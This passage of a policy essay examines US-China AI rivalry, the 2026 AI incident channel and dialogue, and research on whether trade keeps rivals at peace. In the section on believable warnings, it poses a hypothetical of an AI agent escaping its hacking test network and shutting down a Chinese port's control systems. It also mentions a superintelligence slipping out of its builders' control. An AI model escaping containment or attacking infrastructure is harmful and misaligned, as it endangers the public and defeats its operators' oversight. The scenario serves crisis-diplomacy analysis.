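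The United States is only about seven months ahead, which is short of that lead and closer to the tight race he considers most dangerous. He would respond by guarding American laboratories much more closely, since he expects China to steal their methods. The deal at the end of the plan has a deeper problem. The winner's promises would be hard to believe if it had the "complete dominance" he predicts. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, but the US helped create that after the Soviet Union and China had built their own bombs. During its nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, it failed to get Moscow to accept international control.

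The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) had a similar aim. It called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", and that the commission had largely left the programme's design to the executive branch.

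In its recommendation, the commission doesn't discuss how China might respond. Elsewhere in the report, it argues that Xi's concentration of power has raised the risk of miscalculation, and that probably nobody could now dissuade him from a step that might start a catastrophic war. This is a reason to want strong defences, but also to doubt that a lead in AI would restrain him, because deterrence works best on a leader whose advisers are willing to tell him he would lose.

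Some of the commission's own research casts doubt on whether the US can keep its lead by withholding technology. With relatively little computing power, China can put open models to work across its factories, collect data from their use and improve them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper, concludes that even successful controls on the chips for training models may not stop China from building advantages this way. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, similarly testified to the House Select Committee on China (2026) that the US would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI".

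Current officials usually make a narrower claim. When Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence, he was talking about Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Better American models could help protect networks without affecting a decision to invade Taiwan. Bessent also said that competition would not affect the agreement with China to keep humans involved in major military operations.

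Congressional reports from the same month focus on how China gets the technology. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* alleges that Beijing uses legal purchases and smuggling to gain control of "the full AI stack", from chips to applications. The committee thinks this control would strengthen China's military and help the country withstand foreign pressure, as ChinaTechNews (2026) reported. The report makes a case that technology is leaking and that some of it has military value, but the claim that a stronger PLA makes war more likely rests on deterrence theory.

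### Beijing's fear of dependence

Chinese leaders also have reason to distrust exchange, because it leaves China dependent on a supplier that could cut it off. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China needed an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes this as a fairly recent turn. Official documents used to call for international cooperation, but after Washington set out to constrain Chinese AI, many people in China wanted an industry that sanctions could not cripple.

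USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) treats self-reliance as an older ambition, comparing the policy to campaigns going back to Mao Zedong. It adds that China wants to be self-sufficient in "chokepoint" technologies partly to prepare for a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan. Both accounts can be true, since American controls may have strengthened an old aim. Relaxing the controls might weaken the demand for self-reliance if they created it, but if the aim is old, China would probably use imported chips while it learned to replace them.

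China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, which suggests that Beijing is now willing to give up some computing power to avoid depending on American chips, although Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own. If China does become self-sufficient, it will be better protected from American pressure, but a war would also do it less harm, so it would have one less reason to keep the peace.

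American politicians feel much the same about relying on China. In a joint report, the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, many of them small and rural, kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. According to the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the report (2026), the committees also examined whether American open-weight models were good enough to give companies an alternative.

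### Does a lead deter or provoke?

History only partly supports the idea that a technological lead prevents war. The Gulf War shows that a large lead can win a war, but that lead did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait beforehand. In 1948, when only the US had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, though it did not attack. In 1950 China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army against American forces in Korea. A weaker state may doubt that the stronger one will use its full power, or may care enough about the dispute to take the risk. Either could be true of China over Taiwan.

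A lead must also be visible to deter anyone. If an American laboratory built a powerful military system in secret, China would not take it into account. Demonstrating the system could help China copy or counter it, the same problem that Japan faced in 1904. A lead in frontier models would have to produce better weapons, intelligence or cyber operations before it affected the likely result of a war over Taiwan.

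In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence would let the US disarm a nuclear power, China has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps through cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. The US probably could not hide the project, given its size and power use. Beijing might not attack if it failed to grasp what was at stake, but then the US would have no rival to race against. Beijing might also hold off if it still expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

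Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He writes that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous", at least at first, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to avoid a last-ditch attack. He still prefers to race because he thinks falling behind would be worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could reach that conclusion. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally disastrous, building is safer. But the example leaves out the chance that China attacks to stop the project. Holding back is safer if that chance adds more than ten percentage points to the risk of building, or if an agreement that both sides can check cuts the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent.

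The case for deterrence is much stronger for a limited US lead than for the decisive one that Aschenbrenner wants. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence. Better chips, software and conventional weapons could make an invasion of Taiwan look hopeless while leaving China able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so Beijing would have less reason to fear for its survival. A project that promised complete dominance would threaten that survival directly.

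A limited lead would also have to last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any advantage in AI will last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. A short-lived lead could still delay a war, because a government that expects to catch up has a reason to wait. If Beijing came to believe that the gap would keep growing, it would see waiting as a worse option each year.

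## The case for competing while cooperating on shared dangers

Someone can want the United States to keep its lead in AI and still worry that a war could start by accident. Supporters of the third position would therefore limit cooperation to shared dangers, such as a malfunction that looks like an attack, without asking either country to slow down.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and leader of the American side in the AI talks with China, set out a version of this position in New York on 10 November 2026. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that "our interests will not always coincide" and that both governments should be realistic about their differences while they manage the risks together. The arrangement he described includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After Trump visited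 Beijing in May, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly expected future talks to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts (*Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026).

Supporters of this position need to show that accidents and misunderstandings could plausibly lead to war, and that a government would believe a hotline message from its rival when it had most reason to be suspicious. Their argument doesn't depend on whether technology exchange would restrain China or arm it, because a hotline transfers almost no technology.

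### How confidence-building differs from arms control

The talks and alerts that the US and China agreed to in September 2026 leave both free to develop AI as fast as they like. They don't change the balance of AI power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026), a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, therefore judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Arms control limits weapons or their use and usually includes some way of checking compliance.

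Hotlines are easier to accept than a treaty limiting weapons, because a country that obeys the limit can fall behind if its rival cheats but loses little by answering the phone if its rival doesn't. Concern about relative gains should also matter less, since both sides benefit roughly equally from a working hotline.

Lonergan thinks both governments see a trade-off, because they want the military advantages of AI but fear how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But in a 2021 paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

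The United States and China share only some of their fears about AI. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. Beijing might therefore regard a foreign chatbot spreading forbidden political material as a serious AI incident, while Washington would probably call it free speech. The two governments would need to agree on which incidents warrant a warning before either could rely on the other to give one.

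### When a government would believe a warning

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent gets out of its test network and begins shutting down the control systems of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American servers but can't tell whether the agent malfunctioned, criminals stole it or the US military sent it. More systems are failing, and Beijing has a few hours to decide whether to strike back. Then Washington sends a message saying that the agent is American, that nobody ordered an attack and that the company is trying to stop it.

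Washington's denial should change Beijing's mind only if Washington would be less likely to send it after a deliberate attack. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 60 per cent and will retaliate if it thinks one is more likely than not. If Washington would send the same denial whether or not it had attacked deliberately, the denial contains no information, so Beijing's estimate stays at 60 per cent and it retaliates.

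Now suppose that the message also gives the addresses of the servers running the agent and a command that shuts it down. An attacker would not want to give these away. Say that Washington would send them in 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance of an attack:

(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.16

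At 16 per cent, Beijing waits.

The figures are invented, but the reasoning shows what makes a warning believable. The receiving side should be able to check it quickly, in this case by sending the command and seeing whether the port recovers. Sending a false warning should also leave an attacker worse off. A record of accurate alerts about minor incidents would help, because a government that lied over the channel would lose the trust it had built. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Such a system would be useful if a cyberattack damaged ordinary networks.

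A channel can also make things worse. Once Beijing expects an innocent Washington to send a detailed warning, silence begins to look like guilt. Suppose that Beijing's first estimate was only 40 per cent. Without a channel, it would have waited. With one, hours of silence would raise the estimate to 75 per cent:

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

Beijing would then retaliate, even though Washington might be silent only because the company had not reported the accident, or because officials were arguing about who should send the message. A channel between governments therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments, and on someone answering. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, but Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in past crises.

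Even a good warning is less convincing when relations are bad. During a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might be 95 per cent sure that the failure at the port was an attack. The detailed message would reduce this only to about 70 per cent, and Beijing would still retaliate. An attacker might also send a convincing false warning to buy time. Incident alerts are therefore likely to work best in fairly calm periods. They could still prevent a war then by stopping an accident from causing a confrontation.

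### The first talks, 2024 to early 2026

The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The governments did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office in January 2025.

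Biden and Xi reached a more specific understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not say what counts as human control or how either country could check that the other was exercising it. If a leader had five minutes to approve a launch recommended by an AI system, a human would still have made the decision. Lonergan is concerned about AI's growing role throughout military decision-making, most of which the statement does not cover.

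The promise required little of either side, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It still has some value, because officials in each country can cite it against a proposal to automate launch decisions. But it can't reassure a government that already suspects the other of lying about its nuclear forces.

The two countries' leaders next met in October 2025, when Trump and Xi held talks in Busan, South Korea, that focused mainly on trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chipmakers. In its account of the meeting, China named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, but the leaders set up no AI talks. The meeting mattered for AI mainly because it eased a trade war, and the next AI talks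 grew out of the trade negotiations.

Trump went to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. The two sides used the meeting to promote what they call "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to an assessment published by Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the visit also helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. American assessments were less positive. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels, and the Heritage Foundation counted few major new deals.

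Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious when news of a planned AI dialogue came out on 21 July, Asia Times (2026) reported. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls anyway. If Chinese officials share this suspicion, they will be less inclined to trust any warning Washington sends.

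### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The talks began in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng mainly about trade, but the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency".

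Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments then published the results in similar but not identical wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that the two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both versions say that the Dialogue will cover risks and benefits and that the two countries will create a separate communication channel for incidents, but neither explains what an incident is.

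The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list, however, uses "AI" throughout. This difference seems harmless, but disagreement over the meaning of "incident" would be more serious, because officials would have to decide quickly whether an event qualified.

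The two governments also presented the wider relationship differently. China put "strategic stability" at the top of its list, whereas the title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) emphasises fairness and reciprocity. China's separate account of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan quotes, adds that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control". Because these phrases are missing from both the American entry on the Dialogue and China's list of agreed results, they are better evidence of what Xi wants than of what Trump accepted.

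On 28 September China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would keep talking to the United States through the Dialogue, but he also called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, Xinhua reported.

The Chinese text also says the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which could matter as much as the AI channel. In the port example, civilian officials might send the first warning, but military officers would be preparing the response. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details, and the statement gave no date for signing the memorandum.

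Diplomats and security officials took part in the Geneva talks, but in 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He, who is responsible for the economy, have led the talks. China's commerce ministry treated the New York discussion as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement helps because Bessent and He already meet regularly and have their leaders' attention. But neither runs the agencies that would investigate a cyberattack, and a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

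### Shenzhen and the unfinished work

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the Dialogue. He wanted the Dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

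AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target, while the second might let the drone choose alone if a person had approved the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the 2024 nuclear statement, since someone can be involved in a decision without being able to stop it. Readers can't tell from an American official's spoken summary which version Xi accepted.

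It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its November exchange. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still due that month as of 17 November, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, but officials would still have to settle the practical details, which two leaders don't have time to cover in an hour.

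Trump and Xi have another chance to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Trade may again take up most of the time. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides have yet to complete their planned tariff cuts and that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

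None of the AI commitments made since 2024 is legally binding. The table shows how much of their practical detail was public by early December 2026.

| Meeting | Result | Who runs it | What triggers it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views on AI | Diplomats and security officials | A planned meeting | One meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Each country's leaders | A decision on nuclear use | No public test |
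| Busan, October 2025 | Trade deal without an AI channel | Leaders and trade officials | Nothing on AI | None on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Promise of "strategic stability" and more consultation | Leaders | Nothing specific to AI | Talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI Dialogue | Economic officials so far | A planned meeting | New York talks; November exchange unconfirmed |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI incident channel | Not announced | A serious incident, undefined | No reported alert |
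| Washington, September 2026 | Plan for a military crisis memorandum | The two armed forces | Not announced | No reported signing |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | No announced body | A major military action, undefined | No public test |

### The complaint that the agreements are empty

Some observers thought the September agreements contained little. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a republished news report, called Xi's visit "marked more by pomp than substance". It also noted that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, which makes it harder to tell how much effort his administration will put into the Dialogue. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

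These gaps could make the channel dangerous as well as useless. Suppose American officials would send an alert only after a national emergency, while Chinese officials expect one whenever an American model gets out of a test. Chinese officials would then misread American silence after a smaller accident. The governments could reduce this danger without sharing models or chips by agreeing on a short list of reportable events, naming the officials on duty and practising with invented incidents.

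The arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A crisis channel has to work when leaders are angry, asleep or newly in office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". His argument will be stronger once junior officials have met and run the channel themselves.

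A more basic objection is that the main danger is deliberate war, not an accident. If Beijing decided to take Taiwan by force, knowing exactly what the United States would do, an incident alert would not stop it. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that accidents and misreadings account for a fifth of the risk of war, and that a good channel would safely resolve half of them. The channel would then cut the total risk by a tenth, which is a large benefit for a staffed phone line but leaves nine-tenths of the risk in place.

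### The complaint that the agreements give too much away

The opposite criticism is that even this limited cooperation helps China. The planned exchange of testing methods could pass on sensitive knowledge, and so could an alert. If Washington told Beijing that an agent had broken into a port, it would reveal what the agent could do and how its American operators had lost control of it.

Critics can also object that one side could secretly break the Shenzhen understanding. If keeping a human involved makes a weapon slower, the side that kept to the agreement would be at a disadvantage in a battle measured in seconds. The United States might also find a breach harder to hide than China would, because its weapons programmes face questions from Congress and a free press. Aschenbrenner's warning that a rival could secretly break an AI treaty applies here on a smaller scale. It applies much less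 to the incident channel, since a country that sends an alert gives up no weapon.

Beijing might also use the talks as leverage. Because they take place within the trade consultations, Chinese negotiators could offer cooperation on AI incidents in return for access to better chips. So far there is little sign that Washington has agreed to such an exchange. It tightened its limits on chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi met Trump anyway.

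The Shenzhen meeting is evidence that the two governments can restrict each other's technology and keep talking about its dangers. But both had other reasons to meet, since Xi was hosting the regional summit and Trump wanted China to buy more American farm goods. The AI channel would face a harder test if one government had to decide whether to believe the other's warning during a military confrontation.

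## Does economic interdependence keep rivals at peace?

The idea that trade keeps countries at peace is centuries old. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that commerce softens nations' manners, and Kant argued in 1795 that the spirit of commerce was incompatible with war and would take hold of every nation. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested the idea on more than a century of records. Most find that countries that trade heavily with each other fight less, but they disagree about how much of that peace is due to trade. The average result also may not hold for the United States and China.

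### Counting disputes between pairs of countries

The standard study lists pairs of countries year by year and records whether each pair had a militarised dispute that year. The usual data grade disputes by hostility, from threats and displays of force up to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. Researchers then measure how much each pair trades and adjust for other things that affect fighting, such as distance, alliances, military strength and type of government.

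The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett did much to establish this method. They divide the trade between two countries by each country's GDP and use the lower of the two figures, on the theory that the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. The United States and China traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024, or about three per cent of China's GDP and two per cent of America's, so the pair would score two per cent.

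*The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) covered 1950 to 1985, with about 21,000 yearly observations of pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. Pairs that depended more on trade with each other had fewer disputes. Oneal and Russett later extended the data back to 1885 and forward to 1992. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) reports that when both countries depended on their trade with each other, their yearly chance of a dispute was 43 per cent lower than a typical pair's. It was 33 per cent lower for pairs that were more democratic than usual and 24 per cent lower for pairs that belonged to many of the same international organisations.

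These percentages describe disputes, and few disputes become wars. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) counts 1,178 disputes between 1976 and 2014, of which 90 reached the level of war. Trade could therefore prevent many minor clashes without doing much to prevent the kind of war people fear over Taiwan. Somewhat reassuringly, Oneal and Russett find that trade does most to reduce disputes in which soldiers die.

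The records also have gaps where they would be most useful. Oneal and Russett (1999) explain in a footnote to *The Kantian Peace* that they left out most of the pairs of countries that fought in the Korean and Vietnam wars because trade figures were missing. They expect the omission to weaken their own case, because most of those enemies did not trade with each other. It also leaves little data on the Korean War, the only large war that American and Chinese forces have fought against each other.

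### Why researchers got opposite answers

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, came to the opposite conclusion about an earlier period, 1870 to 1938. Pairs of countries with extensive trade ties were more likely to have disputes, and trade made little difference to whether they went to war. Her sample of 14,341 yearly observations contained 270 disputes and 14 wars. Fourteen wars are too few to settle whether trade affects war, but the result on disputes needed an explanation.

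Barbieri's results differ from Oneal and Russett's partly because they measured dependence differently. Barbieri used trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett used it as a share of GDP. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 1,000 and trade 50 with a rival, but one trades 100 in total and the other 500. Both have a dependence of 5 per cent on Oneal and Russett's measure, but on Barbieri's the first scores 50 per cent and the second 10 per cent. A high score on Barbieri's measure can therefore be a sign of a closed economy. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, tested both measures and found that disputes became more likely as the share of total trade rose and less likely as the share of GDP rose.

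The results also depend on which countries are studied. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) re-ran their critics' models on data for 1950 to 1992. They found no link between trade and peace across all pairs of countries, but did find one among neighbours and pairs that included a major power. A sample of all pairs can hide an effect among countries that are able to fight, because it includes many pairs like Bolivia and Nepal, which will stay at peace however little they trade.

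Erik Gartzke also doubted that trade in goods was the most important tie. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), he credited economic development, open financial markets and similar foreign policy interests with much of the peace that others had attributed to democracy. Financial markets could help rivals judge how serious each other's threats are without fighting. If a leader makes a threat and investors start pulling their money out, the leader can back down or accept the loss. A leader who accepts the loss shows the rival that the threat is serious. This mechanism requires investors who can leave freely, so China's capital controls limit how well it can work there.

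### Whether peace causes trade

Companies avoid building factories in a country that their own government may soon be fighting. Part of the link between trade and peace must therefore exist because good relations increase trade. The United States and China are an example. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations over the past decade put about $334 billion of trade at risk worldwide, half of it between the United States and China. Routine diplomatic complaints had no effect on trade, but military conflict and trade disputes did.

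In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny jointly estimated the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade. They found that conflict reduced trade, but trade did not reduce conflict. If they were right, trade appears to prevent conflict because countries already at peace trade more.

Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, replied that this study and a similar one had mishandled distance and country size. Neighbours trade more than distant countries, but they also have more conflicts, because they share borders and can reach each other. A model that explains conflict without accounting for distance will therefore make trade look more dangerous than it is. Large countries also trade more and fight more. Once they adjusted for both distance and size, trade again reduced conflict, and conflict again reduced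 trade.

The rest of the argument is about instruments, which researchers use to isolate the effect of trade on conflict. An instrument is something that changes how much two countries trade but has no other effect on whether they fight. Researchers use it to predict trade, then check whether higher predicted trade goes with fewer disputes. Goenner (2011), in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*, shows that the result depends on the choice of instrument. One that affects fighting directly can give a worse estimate than using no instrument, and can even make trade appear to cause conflict. With instruments he considered suitable, Goenner found that trade reduced conflict. Reuveny and Keshk (2013), in *Reconsidering trade and conflict simultaneity*, replied that such criticism put technique before substance. Ito later tried to reproduce another well-known set of instruments, found coding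 errors in the original data, and abandoned the instruments when the corrected versions didn't work.

The spread of air freight is the most convincing instrument so far for measuring how trade affects conflict. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that cheaper flying helped some pairs of countries far more than others, for reasons unrelated to politics. Lithuania and Iraq gained a lot, because the sea route between them is about 14,000 kilometres and the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS that shares an author with the paper, estimates that doubling trade reduces the chance of military conflict by roughly 30 per cent. The researchers got a similar result from the opening of Soviet airspace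 in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

Planes carry people as well as cargo, so some of the benefit may come from students, tourists and business visitors. The estimate comes mainly from pairs of countries with roundabout sea routes. Ships from Shanghai to Los Angeles cross the Pacific almost as directly as planes do, so the United States and China are more like Germany and Norway. Even so, the air freight study makes it hard to argue that trade and peace are linked only because peace increases trade.

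### A democracy and an authoritarian state

American goods trade with China fell from about $580 billion in 2024 to about $415 billion in 2025, according to the US Census Bureau. If doubling trade cuts the risk of conflict by 30 per cent, a fall of that size should raise the risk by 15 to 20 per cent.

Ito's results suggest that this figure is too high for a democracy and an authoritarian state. He reasons that voters can punish a democratic government for fighting a valuable trading partner, while the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to win elections. In his data, trade is associated with fewer disputes between two democracies and has no detectable effect between two authoritarian states. The estimated effect for mixed pairs is about a quarter as strong as for two democracies, or a third counting only disputes that reached the use of force. Scaling the earlier figure down by the same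 proportion gives a rise in risk of about five per cent. Combining two studies this way is crude, but it shows roughly how much the answer depends on whether China behaves like the average trading partner.

Supply chains look more likely to keep rivals at peace. Ito also measured how much each country's exports depend on parts from the other. By this measure, the effect in mixed pairs is about 60 per cent as large as between democracies, and about 80 per cent as large for disputes involving force. A company can look for a new customer if it loses one, but a factory may have to stop without an essential part, and most chips are parts of this kind.

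All of these studies measure trade or investment, not joint research, visiting scientists or shared AI models, so they can't show that technology exchange prevents war.

Exchanging knowledge probably does less than trade to keep rivals at peace. Trade restrains China only if a war would cut something off, such as a steady supply of American chips or access to a model that runs on American servers. But an open-weight model that Chinese companies have already downloaded will keep running during a war, and Chinese scientists will remember what they learned in American laboratories. Such transfers can strengthen China without giving it much reason to keep the peace. The evidence on trade therefore supports selling access more than it supports giving away the technology.

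Governments have less to fear from a war if they expect trade to recover quickly. *Come sail your ships around me* (*Defence and Peace Economics*, 2026) finds that trade rebounded within months of one of the worst shipping disruptions in decades, because shipping companies adapted. Adapting to a war between the United States and China would be harder, since each government would try to stop its own companies from supplying the enemy.

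### Why expected trade may matter more

A government deciding whether to fight cares about the trade it will have in the future. The political scientist Dale Copeland built his theory of trade expectations on this point, first in a 1996 article and then in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that heavy dependence makes a country peaceful when it expects trade to continue and dangerous when it expects to be cut off.

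Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country as long as it lasts. If its partner cuts off trade, the country loses 20, because it has built its industry around imports it can no longer get. War would be worth −5. If the country thinks trade has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, peace is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, peace is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −11, and war looks better, even if the country is trading just as much as in the first case.

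A country that depends on trade a fifth as much would gain 2 while trade lasts and lose 4 if it ends.

| Value of peace (war is worth −5) | 90% chance that trade continues | 30% chance that trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily dependent country | 7 | −11 |
| Lightly dependent country | 1.4 | −2.2 |

The heavily dependent country fights if it thinks trade has less than a 50 per cent chance of continuing, while the lightly dependent country stays at peace whether or not it expects trade to continue.

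This is a form of the commitment problem. The supplier may sincerely promise to keep selling, but the customer knows that a later government could break it. The theory also helps explain why statistics on current trade give mixed results, since the same volume of trade can calm one country and frighten another. The theory's weakness is that nobody records expectations year by year, so Copeland relies heavily on what leaders wrote and said in private. A historian who knows that a war followed can always find a leader who was worried about trade.

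### Britain and Germany in 1914

The First World War is the standard objection to the idea that trade keeps the peace. Just before the war, Germany was Britain's second-largest customer after India, and Britain was Germany's largest. The British writer Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable, because modern wealth depended on credit and commerce and an army that seized a rich country would destroy much of the wealth it wanted. He thought war would be futile, though people often remember him as having said it was impossible. He wrote the book because he feared that governments had not recognized this futility.

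Angell was largely right about the cost of war, but the governments fought anyway. In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argue that the war wasn't a failure of interdependence. The crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and spread first to Russia, in a part of Europe with much weaker economic ties. Britain, France and Germany had much closer ties and had settled several earlier crises without fighting, including two over Morocco. They entered the war in 1914 because of their alliances and because Germany invaded Belgium.

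Gartzke and Lupu's account explains well where World War I began, but it is less comforting about how the war spread. Trade did not stop Britain and Germany from fighting each other once the quarrel involved countries they thought they could not abandon. Trade may prevent two countries from starting a war over their own disputes and still fail when a third party draws them in. A war between the United States and China would probably begin over Taiwan, so 1914 is a worrying precedent even if Gartzke and Lupu are right.

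Copeland puts more weight on German fears about the future. Germany's leaders saw Russia growing stronger and worried that rival empires would close their markets to German goods. Many historians think the fear of Russia's military strength mattered more. If so, trade with Britain was too small a consideration to change the decision to go to war.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's case supports Copeland much more strongly. Japan had been fighting a war of conquest in China since 1937, and it bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which opposed that war. Washington reduced trade with Japan in stages, letting a commercial treaty lapse in January 1940 and ending sales of scrap iron and steel that autumn. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile,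 which controlled the oil of the East Indies, took similar steps.

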